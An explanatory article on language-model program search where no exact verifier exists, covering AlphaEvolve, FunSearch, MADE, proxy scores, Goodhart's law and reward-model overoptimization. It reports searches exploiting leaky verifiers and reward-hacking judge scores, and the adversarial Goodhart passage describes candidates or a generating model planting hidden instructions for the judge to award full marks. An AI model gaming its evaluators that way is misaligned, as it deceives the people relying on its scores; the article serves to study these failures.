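# Program search on problems that lack an automatic verifier

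## What an automatic verifier does, and three ways of lacking one

In program search, a language model writes candidate programs to solve a problem, a fixed piece of code runs and scores each one, and the best candidates go back to the model as material for its next attempt. A run may produce thousands or millions of candidates, far more than anyone could read, so the outcome depends on the score. The method's best-known results come from combinatorics, algorithm design and the tuning of computer systems, where a short program can compute the score exactly. No such program exists for many other things people would like to improve this way, such as proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, research ideas and designs. People then use a substitute, often a second language model acting as judge, and the search moves towards whatever the substitute scores highly.

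An exact evaluator, also called an automatic verifier, is a program that scores any candidate correctly and repeatably by the definition of the task. When no exact evaluator exists, whatever supplies the score instead is a substitute evaluator. It gives a proxy score for the target quality, which is the property the searcher wants. A higher score from an exact evaluator means a better candidate by definition, but someone has to show that the same is true of a proxy score.

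### The search cycle

Researchers had already paired language models with evolutionary algorithms, mostly on synthetic problems. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applied the combination to open problems. Its system, FunSearch, was developed at Google DeepMind and is based on the observation that many problems are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to evaluate. One such problem is finding the largest cap set in n dimensions. A cap set is a set of points with n coordinates, each 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line (lines wrap around at the edges). In two dimensions the largest cap set has four points, for instance (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,2). In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points to choose from, and nobody knows the maximum size.

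Checking a proposed set is still easy. In the keynote *FunSearch*, Romera-Paredes (2024) split the check into two steps, first verifying that the candidate is a cap set and then counting its points. FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. Only four of 140 runs found a set that large, and the project drew on the order of a million samples from the model. Such a low yield is tolerable only because rejecting a failure takes almost no computation.

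FunSearch evolved a single function of ten or twenty lines. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, presented two years later, rewrites whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). It found a procedure for multiplying two 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method requires. Google has offered AlphaEvolve for sale to all its cloud customers since July 2026 (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*).

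The user of AlphaEvolve supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function, which Novikov and colleagues call h. The system then repeats one cycle:

1. It samples parents. A database holds earlier programs with their scores. The controller draws one program to modify and a few others as inspiration, favouring high scorers while keeping some variety in the pool.
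2. It builds the prompt from those programs, their scores and whatever background the user has provided.
3. A language model generates a change, written as passages of code to find and passages to put in their place. The controller applies the change to the parent, and the result is a child program.
4. The function h runs the child and returns one or more numbers, by convention higher for better.
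5. The child enters the database with its scores, and a later cycle may draw it as a parent.

When Novikov and colleagues switched off the accumulation and gave the model the same initial program every time, performance dropped markedly on both problems they tried, matrix multiplication and packing spheres around a central sphere.

### What the function h supplies

The function h maps a solution to a set of numbers. For mathematical problems, it is usually very simple. In Novikov and colleagues' example, a search for the largest graph with a given property, h runs the evolved code to produce a graph, checks whether the property holds, and returns the graph's size. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives a problem of this type, which is to draw as many edges as possible on 50 vertices without creating a triangle or a cycle of length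 four. A few lines of code can look for the forbidden cycles and count the edges.

Those few lines are correct, so a graph that passes with a count of 170 edges has that many edges and no forbidden cycle, however strange the program that drew it. They also give the same graph the same score every time, so if two candidates score differently, their graphs differ. And they take little computing time. FunSearch needed evaluations to take at most about twenty minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can spend around 100 hours of computing on a candidate by spreading the work over many machines, and it saves computing with a cascade, in which a candidate must pass easy tests before it gets the hard ones.

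The function h also protects the search from the language model's mistakes. A model may give a plausible but false account of what its proposed change to a program will do. This hardly matters when h evaluates the program, because a bad one scores badly and leaves few descendants. Novikov and colleagues credit this protection with letting AlphaEvolve run for many steps. They contrast AlphaEvolve with AI Co-Scientist, another Google system, which uses natural language for both its hypotheses and its criteria for judging them.

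A check for correctness is not quite enough, because the search also needs a score that separates better failed attempts from worse ones. Romera-Paredes and colleagues placed theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope because it was unclear how to give an unfinished proof a rich enough score. Georgiev and colleagues met a milder form of this difficulty when searching for ways to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. Counting the touching cylinders was the obvious score, but a continuous function of the distances between them guided the search better. That score already differs from the goal, but this does little harm because anyone can check at the end whether the cylinders touch.

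An evaluator written as a program can still be inexact. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit "leaky" verifiers, for example when a condition such as positivity had to hold everywhere but the code tested it only at discrete points. When Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to speed up attention, a component of language models, the evaluator compared each new version with the original on randomized inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs, which random tests could not establish. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a page in the user guide for the commercial service, warns about floating-point edge cases and leaked test data that artificially raise scores.

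Writing a good h can therefore be most of the work. The commercial service provides the models, the database and the prompt builder, but customers must supply the evaluator, according to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*. Georgiev and colleagues needed up to a few hours, on average, to set up a problem, but the subject experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led the search to valid solutions.

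### A proof, an idea and a design

All of that assumes someone can, with enough care, turn the task into an h. Some tasks are hard to convert in this way, for different reasons, and the reason determines what a substitute evaluator can achieve.

Each step of a proof written in prose must follow from what came before. This standard is exact, and mathematicians broadly agree on how to apply it, but no program applies it to ordinary mathematical language. If someone translates the proof into a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check every step, so the problem again has an exact evaluator. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026), in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, paired teams of agents with formal checking in this way.

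The difficulty lies in translating prose proofs into a formal language such as Lean. Georgiev and colleagues found this when they used AlphaEvolve to construct Kakeya sets (sets that contain a line in every direction) over finite fields. In three dimensions, a reasoning system called Deep Think derived a formula for the size of a set. The researchers could compare the formula with sizes computed for several primes, and another system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof. There was also no exact formula to compare with computed sizes, so the researchers checked the proof by hand. Better translation tools allow more proofs to be checked automatically, but a search over prose proofs still needs a way to score the ones nobody has translated.

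Checking the final answer instead does not help much. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out that a model can reach a right answer by flawed reasoning, and that many theorems have no numerical answer to compare. They also found that models trained on final answers often judged proofs with obvious flaws to be valid, so they trained a dedicated proof checker.

Whether a research idea is right depends on facts about the world that only slow work can establish. Someone has to run an experiment to find out whether a proposed drug target matters or a new training method beats the old one, because reading the proposal more carefully will not settle it. Sometimes a simulation can replace the experiment. Novikov and colleagues evolved a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres by replaying past workloads in a simulator. After they deployed the rule, measurements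 across the fleet confirmed the simulator's results, with an average of 0.7% of computing capacity recovered. That simulator relied on years of engineering and a well-understood system. Such simulators are seldom available for hypotheses in biology, and Novikov and colleagues note that only some experiments in the natural sciences can be simulated or automated.

People's judgment is the only standard for some qualities of a design, such as how clear a page layout is or how pleasant a room is to sit in. Engineering designs are often different. A chip layout, for example, has a measurable area and power draw, and AlphaEvolve can reduce both. But when the goal is a layout that people find clear, a later experiment can only reveal what people think of it. People also disagree, so the goal isn't settled until someone decides whose judgments count and how to combine them.

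These differences affect what can later correct a substitute for a verifier. If an expert finds a gap in a proof, every judge that accepted the proof was wrong. A failed experiment can likewise show that a judge rated a research idea too highly, though the fault may lie in how the experiment was carried out. A judge of designs can be corrected only by asking more people, or better-chosen ones.

### Noise, expense and systematic error

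A missing evaluator is a different problem from a noisy or an expensive one. Suppose the score that an evaluator gives to a candidate x is

s(x) = q(x) + b(x) + e,

where q(x) is the target quality, b(x) is an error that recurs every time the evaluator scores x, and e is a random error that averages zero. Averaging n independent measurements divides the standard deviation of the random part by √n. If the timing of a program varies by 4 milliseconds from run to run, sixteen runs bring the uncertainty of the average down to 1 millisecond. The systematic part, b(x), stays where it was. A test machine that keeps data in fast memory, when customers' machines will not, makes a program look too quick on the first run and on the ten-thousandth.

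If the error b were the same for every candidate, it wouldn't change their ranking, so it wouldn't harm the search. But when b varies between candidates, the search can raise the score by finding candidates with a larger error.

Repeated checks of a proof illustrate both kinds of error. Shao and colleagues had their model examine each candidate proof 64 times and looked for one that passed every time. If each examination independently has a one-in-ten chance of noticing a particular flaw, all 64 will miss it about once in 850 cases. But if the model does not recognise that type of flaw at all, 64 examinations are no better than one. Shao and colleagues also had mathematicians grade the highest-scoring proofs, and they can catch flaws that the model misses every time.

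Fixing the random seed, a common way to make a noisy evaluator repeatable, makes an unlucky error permanent. The same candidate then always receives the same score, so e becomes part of b.

Slowness is the easier problem to handle. A slow evaluator can still be accurate, and the searcher can examine fewer candidates or screen them with quick tests first. Doing the research can be considered a very slow evaluator for a single research idea, but a search needs thousands of scores from one procedure that accepts any candidate. Each research idea needs a different experiment, with its own equipment and ways of going wrong.

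### Where AlphaEvolve's makers draw the line

Novikov and colleagues name the need for an automated evaluator as AlphaEvolve's main limitation, and they put tasks that require manual experimentation out of scope. When a desirable trait, such as a program's simplicity, is hard to express in the evaluation function h, a separate language model can grade it. The grade is then either added to the other scores that steer the search or used to discard candidates. They have not optimized the system for evaluation by language models, and they suggest having models comment on high-level ideas before code execution takes over. Such grading calls for caution, because Georgiev and colleagues later found that the weak points AlphaEvolve exploited in their experiments included unreliable queries to cheap language models.

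*Quantify the optimization target*, Google Cloud's 2026 user guide, is stricter. It says AlphaEvolve cannot search where a person must judge each solution by hand. The score must be computed by code, "never by the LLM, and never by a person", and the same candidate must always get the same score. The guide advises against using a language model's raw rubric grades as the live score. It calls them slow and noisy, and warns that the search is quick to "reward-hack" them, meaning that it learns to earn high grades without the quality they should indicate. For subjective goals, it recommends fitting a fixed scoring function to an expert's choices between pairs of candidates. If nothing produces a number automatically, the customer must first build a surrogate or a simulation that does.

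This rule separates scores that a machine can compute from those it cannot, but it doesn't distinguish exact evaluators from substitutes. A function fitted to an expert's choices meets the guide's conditions because it is automatic, takes little compute and is perfectly repeatable, yet it can still give the worse design a higher score.

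## How selection magnifies the errors of a substitute score

A scoring function that sometimes ranks the worse of two designs higher does limited harm when someone uses it to choose between only two. It does more harm in a search, which uses it to choose among thousands and keeps the designs with the highest scores. Those designs score highest partly because they are good and partly because the function overrates them. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) describes the same effect when a system samples many answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score.

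### Drift, empty optimization and overoptimization

Candidates drift when, over successive rounds, they move toward features that the proxy score rewards and the target does not. If a judge favours long research proposals, and the proposals double in length over fifty rounds without the extra pages making them more useful, they have drifted. Their quality may still be rising for other reasons.

Empty optimization is a rise in the proxy score with no measurable rise in target quality. Overoptimization is a further rise in the proxy score while target quality falls. To detect either one, the searcher has to plot both quantities against selection pressure, which grows with the number of candidates compared and the number of rounds. The searcher has to measure target quality with an outside assessment, one that the search never selected on. A small assessment can miss a small gain, so a run that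 looks empty when experts rate twenty candidates may show a gain when they rate two hundred.

A change in the judge's standards during a run can look like any of these problems. A person may grow more lenient after the hundredth design, or a company may update the model behind a language-model judge. The score then rises even if the candidates stay the same. The searcher can check for this by saving some early candidates and having the judge score them again later.

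| | Proxy score during the run | Target quality | Saved early candidates, scored again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful search | rises | rises, usually by less | same scores |
| Drift | rises | may rise, stay level or fall | same scores |
| Empty optimization | rises | stays level, within measurement error | same scores |
| Overoptimization | keeps rising | falls, often after an early rise | same scores |
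| Changing standards | may move with no change in the candidates | unrelated to the change in standards | different scores |

### Choosing the best of N

The simplest model has one round of selection. Each candidate has a quality Q, which the search cannot measure, and a score S = Q + E, where E is the judge's error. Q and E are independent and follow normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviations σ_Q and σ_E. The search draws N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score.

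S is then also normal, with variance σ_Q² + σ_E². Let m_N stand for the average value of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. It follows that

average score of the chosen candidate = m_N √(σ_Q² + σ_E²).

Among candidates with a given score s, the standard result for normal variables gives

average quality at score s = s × σ_Q² / (σ_Q² + σ_E²).

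Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the same formula. As they interpret it, selection divides its effort between quality and noise in proportion to their variances. Putting the two lines together,

average quality of the chosen candidate = m_N σ_Q² / √(σ_Q² + σ_E²).

With both standard deviations equal to 1, half of the winning score is error:

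| Candidates (N) | Score of the chosen one | Its true quality | Quality an exact evaluator would have found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The judge's overestimate grows from 1.09 to 2.29 as the search gets larger, but quality also keeps rising, so this model never produces empty optimization or overoptimization. The highest-scoring candidate is still the best choice, and a searcher who knows the two variances can correct for the overestimate by halving that candidate's score.

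In this model, experts' disagreement with a judge's ranking of the last ten candidates does not show that the search failed. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves that, when quality varies more than error, the correlation between score and quality among candidates above a cut-off shrinks to zero as the cut-off rises, even though their average quality keeps growing. The paper calls this case benign, and the result also holds when quality and error are correlated.

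Averaging several judgments of each candidate helps a lot if their errors are independent. With four judgments per candidate, σ_E halves and the quality of the top-scoring candidate among 1,000 rises from 2.29 to 2.90. With sixteen, it rises to 3.14. Averaging can help even when the total number of judgments is fixed. Judging 250 candidates four times each gives a quality of about 2.5, compared with 2.29 from judging 1,000 candidates once each.

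### Errors with heavy tails

Normally distributed errors are almost never many times larger than their standard deviation. An error has a heavy tail if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly, as x grows, than every exponential function e^(−tx) with t above zero, as it does under a power law. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes a search that keeps only candidates scoring above a rising threshold. It proves that if the error is independent of quality and has a regular kind of heavy tail, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average quality of the survivors approaches the average of all candidates as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough instead, and quality has no upper limit, the survivors' average quality grows without bound.

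Suppose that quality is normal with standard deviation 1, and that the error in the score exceeds x with probability 1/x³. An error above 20 occurs once in 8,000 candidates, but a quality above even 10 occurs less than once in 10²³. A candidate that scores 20 is therefore almost certainly an ordinary one with an enormous error, and its score is almost useless for judging its quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) concludes that when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality has, score and quality are even negatively correlated among the top scorers.

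Kwa and colleagues also checked whether real scoring models behave this way. They used two open reward models, trained to predict which answers people prefer, to score 30,000 random sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a language model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. A targeted search for sequences with extreme scores found only modest scores. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, so heavy tails are probably not the usual reason these models fail.

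A judge can mislead a search even if its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is normal with standard deviation 1, and the judge scores every candidate whose quality is above 1 or below −1 exactly right. It adds a normal error with standard deviation 2 to the scores of the middling candidates. A score above 6 could then come from a candidate whose quality really is above 6, which appears about once in a billion, or from a middling candidate with a large positive error, which appears about once in 800. As the threshold rises, almost all the candidates that pass it are middling, so their average quality never gets above 1, however high their scores. The harm depends on where the judge makes its large errors, which an overall accuracy figure does not show.

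### A rare flaw

Other judges are right about nearly everything and badly wrong about a few candidates. Imagine a judge that scores perfectly except when a candidate contains one particular flaw, in which case it gives a score of 10, higher than any sound candidate will realistically get. One candidate in 1,000 has the flaw, and those candidates have an average quality of 0. The probability that a search meets at least one of them is

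1 − 0.999^N,

which is 1% for 10 candidates, about 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. Once the flaw appears, it wins. The average quality of the winner is therefore 0.999^N × m_N, which comes to 1.52 for 10 candidates, 2.27 for 100 and only 1.19 for 1,000. It peaks at around 130 candidates and is close to zero by 5,000. This small model is enough to produce overoptimization, and it does so with a judge that is right 99.9% of the time. If experts had checked the judge on 100 random candidates before the search, they would have had a 90% chance of seeing no mistake at all.

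Averaging does not remove this mistake, because it is part of b(x), the recurring error in the earlier equation. A second judge that misses a different flaw would help. If the two flaws occur independently, only one candidate in a million has both, and a search that uses the lower of the two scores will rarely find one. Two judges built from the same language model are less likely to miss different flaws.

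Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking ...*, tested this with simulated robots, where they could control the errors in the scoring. A model proposed up to 75 short movements at each decision, a simulator predicted the result of each, and the robot carried out the one with the best combined score for safety and progress. The researchers introduced errors into the simulator used for scoring but not into the one that carried out the movements. They then took a set of saved decisions, kept only the movements that the faulty simulator predicted to be safe, and chose the one with the most progress. With 5 candidates per decision, 95 of the chosen movements were unsafe, compared with 161 when there were 75 candidates. A filter based on the faulty simulator's predictions cannot remove these movements, because the simulator predicts that they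 are safe.

In one task, placing a frying pan, increasing the number of candidates from 5 to 75 raised the predicted score of the chosen movements from 0.119 to 0.196, while their true score fell from slightly above zero to slightly below. Khattar and colleagues picked out that task because it showed the effect strongly. Over all 60 test cases, going from 1 candidate to 75 with the faulty simulators still raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for a perfect simulator. On average, the errors removed about half of the benefit of searching, and in some tasks they made the results worse than with no search.

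### Measured curves, 2022 to 2026

Gao and colleagues were the first to carefully measure how target quality changes as a language model is optimized against a reward model. Collecting human judgments at every point would have cost too much, so they defined target quality as the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on the labels, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and optimized answers against the smaller models.

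They did this in two ways. Best-of-n draws n answers and keeps the top scorer, as in the models above. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, step by step, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. To put both on one axis, Gao and colleagues measured how far the resulting distribution of answers, π, had moved from the original distribution π₀. Their measure starts from the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

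KL = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers x. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as π favours answers that were unlikely before. The distance d is the square root of KL. For best-of-n, KL equals log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is 1.18 for 10 answers, 2.43 for 1,000 and 3.16 for 60,000. The gain in target quality followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

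reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method. In the best-of-n curve, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), though its formula is unreliable very close to d = 0. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

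The α term has a counterpart in the normal model. The average maximum m_N grows roughly as √(2 log N), and d grows roughly in proportion to it. With independent normal error, the true score therefore rises almost linearly with d, but more slowly than the proxy score, so this kind of error cannot explain the downward bend. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to reward models failing on answers unlike those they were trained on, and larger reward models had a smaller β. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to training methods that use no separate reward model.

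Research since then has confirmed that quality can rise and then fall, even when the target is exactly defined. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports this pattern for best-of-N on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, so the decline doesn't occur only when one model grades another. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, for best-of-n and a wider class of selection methods, average target quality changes direction at most once. It can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. If there is a peak, a searcher with some outside measurements can look for it and stop there.

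Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of training data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. If M is the number of comparisons used to fit the scoring model and K is the KL divergence the search may spend, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

They derived this from a model of choosing among normally distributed candidates with noisy feedback. To test the predicted effect of data, they trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and selected from up to 8,192 answers. The formula fitted well, although plain log M fitted almost as well and, in two of the noisy-label tests, slightly better. Under this rule, squaring the number of comparisons raises the ceiling by only about 41%. KL for best-of-N is close to log N − 1, so the rule also implies that the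 useful number of candidates grows only in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons. There is therefore little reason to search through a million designs using a scoring function fitted to a few hundred of an expert's choices, the kind Google Cloud's guide recommends for subjective goals.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports that more accurate judges can train worse writers. In its experiments, language models were trained to write stories, with other language models as judges and a larger one as the reference for quality. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the reference more often on a fixed set of story pairs than judges that answered at once. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, writers trained by the judges that answered at once reached a higher peak rating from the reference. Writers trained by the reasoning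 judges also lost more between their peak and the end of training, 130 rating points on average compared with 60. One version of a reasoning judge was a better trainer at 79.2% accuracy than a later version was at 82.3%.

The reference was trained on votes on Reddit stories, and when Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare the outputs, it chose those of the writers trained with quick judges in 42 of 80 cases, an inconclusive result. Their study therefore doesn't establish which kind of judge produces stories that people prefer. It does give a direct example of a judge's accuracy on a fixed test failing to predict what happens when a model optimizes against that judge. It also complicates a finding by Gao and colleagues, whose larger language model peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller one. With a reasoning judge, Raychev and colleagues saw their largest writer peak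 at about step 130 of training and the next largest at about step 320. Steps and distance are different measures, so both results can be true.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the general name for these failures. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which can occur together.

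The normal model above describes regressional Goodhart, in which selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors. If a judge rates 1,000 research ideas with some random noise, the top idea will be worse than its rating suggests, though probably better than most. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest form to deal with, because a statistical correction is enough.

In extremal Goodhart, selection moves into a region where the relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Suppose more detailed proofs tend to be more reliable among ordinary proofs, and a judge has learned to reward detail. A search can then produce a forty-page proof that spells out trivial steps but leaves a gap on page thirty. No statistical correction based on ordinary proofs would have revealed this problem. Gao and colleagues mention the same problem with the length of answers.

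Causal Goodhart arises only from intervening on a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. Careful researchers usually give precise sample sizes, so choosing existing proposals that have them may well find the better ones. But a model that edits a proposal can add a precise sample size without doing the planning that normally produces one. Program search can run into this problem because it rewrites candidates as well as choosing among them.

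Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. A page submitted to a design search might contain hidden instructions for the language-model judge to award full marks. The model that writes the candidates could also insert such instructions if it had learned to pursue the score and knew something about the judge. Gao and colleagues thought the models they used in 2022 were too weak for such strategies, and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models became capable of them.

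### What repeated rounds add

Most of these calculations so far concern a single choice. In program search, the chosen candidates become parents and pass on their errors. Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolutionary selection as an important case because the candidates chosen in one generation determine which ones are likely in the next.

Suppose each round produces ten children of the current best candidate. Each child inherits its parent's quality and error, plus independent normal changes to each with standard deviation 1. The highest-scoring child gains on average 1.09 in quality and 1.09 in error per round. After ten rounds, or 100 candidates, quality has reached 10.9 and the score 21.8, whereas a single choice from 100 unrelated candidates reached a quality of only 1.77. Program search is powerful because gains accumulate across rounds, but with a substitute evaluator error accumulates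 too, here at the same rate as quality.

In practice the two rates do not stay equal. A layout that is already clear leaves little room for improvement, but there may still be many ways to raise the judge's score. If the children's quality now varies with a standard deviation of only 0.1, while their error still varies by 1, then only 0.01/1.01, or about 1%, of each further gain in score comes from quality. The score keeps rising almost as before while quality barely improves, which is empty optimization. If the features that raise the score also make the layout worse, quality begins to fall and the run passes into overoptimization.

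Only recurring errors can build up through selection. A child program has many of its parent's features, so it inherits whatever the judge overrates in them, but it does not inherit a score that was too high by chance. A chance error can still do damage if the database stores the score permanently, because the search will keep choosing the overrated program as a parent. Rescoring parents periodically fixes that problem, but not the inherited error.

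Repeated rounds of selection also spread a rare flaw quickly. Suppose one of 1,000 candidates has the flaw from the earlier example, and the top 100 produce ten children each, which inherit the flaw if their parent has it. The flawed candidate is one of the 100 parents, so ten children, or 1% of the first new generation, have the flaw. All ten become parents, so 10% of the second generation has it. Those 100 candidates then become all the parents of the third generation, and every candidate in it has the flaw. In Raychev and colleagues' study, where training also ran over many rounds, 94% of the stories from one highly rated writer had the same opening line.

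The candidates also move further from anything the judge was tested on. Best-of-n sampling stays near the original distribution because its KL divergence from that distribution grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the result of the last, and Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Program search also builds each step on the last, so it can move away from its starting point much faster than best-of-n does with the same number of candidates.

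One remedy is to retrain the judge on fresh human judgments of the current candidates. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing a reinforcement-learning run of total distance d into k stages, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final quality. Going from one stage to two gains as much as going from eight to sixteen. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, likewise reports that retraining slows overoptimization with diminishing gains. Retraining leaves the loss from ordinary noise, in the α term, unchanged. It also changes the judge's standards partway through the run, so the searcher must rescore the old candidates before comparing them with new ones.

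## Language-model judges as the score

A language-model judge is a language model prompted or trained to evaluate candidates. It is the most common substitute for an exact evaluator of text, charts and whole software projects. Judges return several kinds of output, and each affects a search differently.

### What a judge returns

A judge's simplest output is a single grade, such as 7 out of 10. Any search algorithm can use one, but whole-number grades produce many ties, and the number doesn't show what is wrong with the candidate. One way to avoid ties is to ask the model a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text is a good story on the requested topic, and use the probability it assigns to "yes" as the score.

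With a rubric, the judge answers a list of yes-or-no questions, and the score is the share answered yes. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 500 instructions that experts broke down into 2,250 such questions. If an instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, for example, separate questions cover the number of reviews and the length of each. Human graders agreed with one another more often on the yes-or-no questions than on overall grades from 1 to 5, especially for the harder instructions. A short program could answer some of the questions exactly, so breaking up a task also shows which parts need a judge.

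A judge can also act as a pass-or-fail filter that removes candidates before ranking. Or it can write criticism that goes into the prompt for the next proposal, so that the judge affects what the search generates as well as what it keeps. Many systems instead ask the judge which of two candidates is better.

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) describes an early evolutionary search in which language models both write and score the candidates. The system keeps texts in a grid whose cells stand for different kinds of text, such as stories that range from romance to horror. In each of 2,000 iterations, it picks a text from the grid and has a model write a similar one. A judge then decides which cell the new text belongs in and scores its quality by the yes-or-no method. The new text replaces the one already in that cell if it scores higher.

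Co-authors and colleagues then rated a selection of the texts without knowing which method had produced them. They gave texts from the grid search an average rating of 3.90, compared with 4.13 for texts sampled from a fixed prompt without any search. Texts from a search that selected only on the judge's quality score averaged 3.53. On a measure that combined quality with variety, the grid search and the fixed prompt scored almost the same. The study was small, but it found no evidence that selecting on the judge's score improved individual texts. The judge's scores mostly followed the human ratings, but the correlation dropped for scores between 0.995 and 1. A search ends up in that range, and the paper suggests that reward hacking may occur there.

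### MADE, step by step

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution without an Oracle*, proposed judges as a complete replacement for the exact evaluator, which they call an oracle. Their system is MADE, short for Multi-Agent Decomposed Evolution, and it works as follows:

1. A language model called the requirement decomposer turns the user's instruction into k requirements that can be checked separately. For a chart, one might be that it is a scatter plot and another that it has a title.
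2. A second model, the creator, writes four candidates.
3. The system renders each candidate, for instance by running its code to draw the chart, and discards any that fail.
4. A third model, the judge, checks each requirement. It returns a 1 or a 0 for each, along with written feedback on what is missing.
5. The candidate's fitness is the share of requirements met, (v₁ + … + v_k)/k.
6. The best candidates pass unchanged into the next generation, and the top half become parents. The creator revises the parents using the judge's feedback, and the revised versions fill the remaining places.

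Steps 3 to 6 repeat for three rounds, or until a candidate meets every requirement. Zhao and colleagues used a small OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-nano, as the creator and a stronger one, gpt-4o, as the judge.

Splitting the task into requirements is meant to make the score less noisy. Averaging the k verdicts reduces independent random errors, but not a mistake that the judge makes on every requirement. It also doesn't help with a quality that the decomposer left off the list, so a chart can meet every listed requirement and still mislead its readers.

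MADE's searches are also very short. Its four candidates and three rounds give at most 16 candidates per task, whereas AlphaEvolve uses thousands. With so little selection pressure, a judge's errors have few chances to build up, so success here would be weak evidence that a search a hundred times longer would also succeed.

### Who graded the results

Zhao and colleagues tested MADE on four benchmarks. DevAI consists of 55 small software projects. BigGen covers abilities such as reasoning and planning, InfoBench is Qin and colleagues' set of instructions, and MatPlotBench requires code that draws scientific charts.

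| Benchmark and measure | Starting point | After evolution | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DevAI, requirements met | 48.49% (best of the first four candidates) | 61.92% | not stated |
| DevAI, projects fully solved | 3.64% (best of the first four candidates) | 1.82% | not stated |
| BigGen, average grade from 1 to 5 | 4.28 (one attempt) | 4.90 | MADE's judge |
| InfoBench hard set, all requirements met | 72% (one attempt) | 95% | not stated; GPT-4 is the benchmark's usual grader |
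| MatPlotBench, similarity to a reference chart, 0 to 100 | 46.20 (one attempt by gpt-4.1-mini) | 59.85 | MADE's judge |

On BigGen, the same judge guided the search and gave the final grades. There was no outside assessment, so the rise from 4.28 to 4.90 could reflect better answers, answers fitted to the judge without being better, or a mixture. The final grades were also close to the maximum in all nine categories, which leaves little room to tell a good answer from a better one.

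The InfoBench result is easier to believe. Experts wrote the benchmark's questions, and many concern things a reader can count. The answers also got slightly shorter, from 2,025 to 1,987 characters on average, so padding cannot explain the gain. But if GPT-4 did the grading, as is usual for this benchmark, the grader was another model from the company that made both the judge and the creator. The starting point was also a single attempt, so some of the gain may come from choosing among several.

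MatPlotBench's scores have a firmer basis, because the judge compares each chart with a human-checked reference. *MatPlotAgent* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, reports a correlation above 0.8 with human ratings, but it compared averages over random groups of charts. Errors on single charts partly cancel in such averages, whereas a search has to choose single charts. *Drawing Pandas* (2024) used gpt-4o, MADE's judge model, on a different set of charts and compared its grades with one human scorer's. The correlation was 0.85 for how well a chart fitted the task but only 0.66 for its similarity to a reference, which is what MatPlotBench measures. *VegaChat* (2026) collected three human ratings for each of 171 charts and found that MatPlotBench's scoring aligned well with them.

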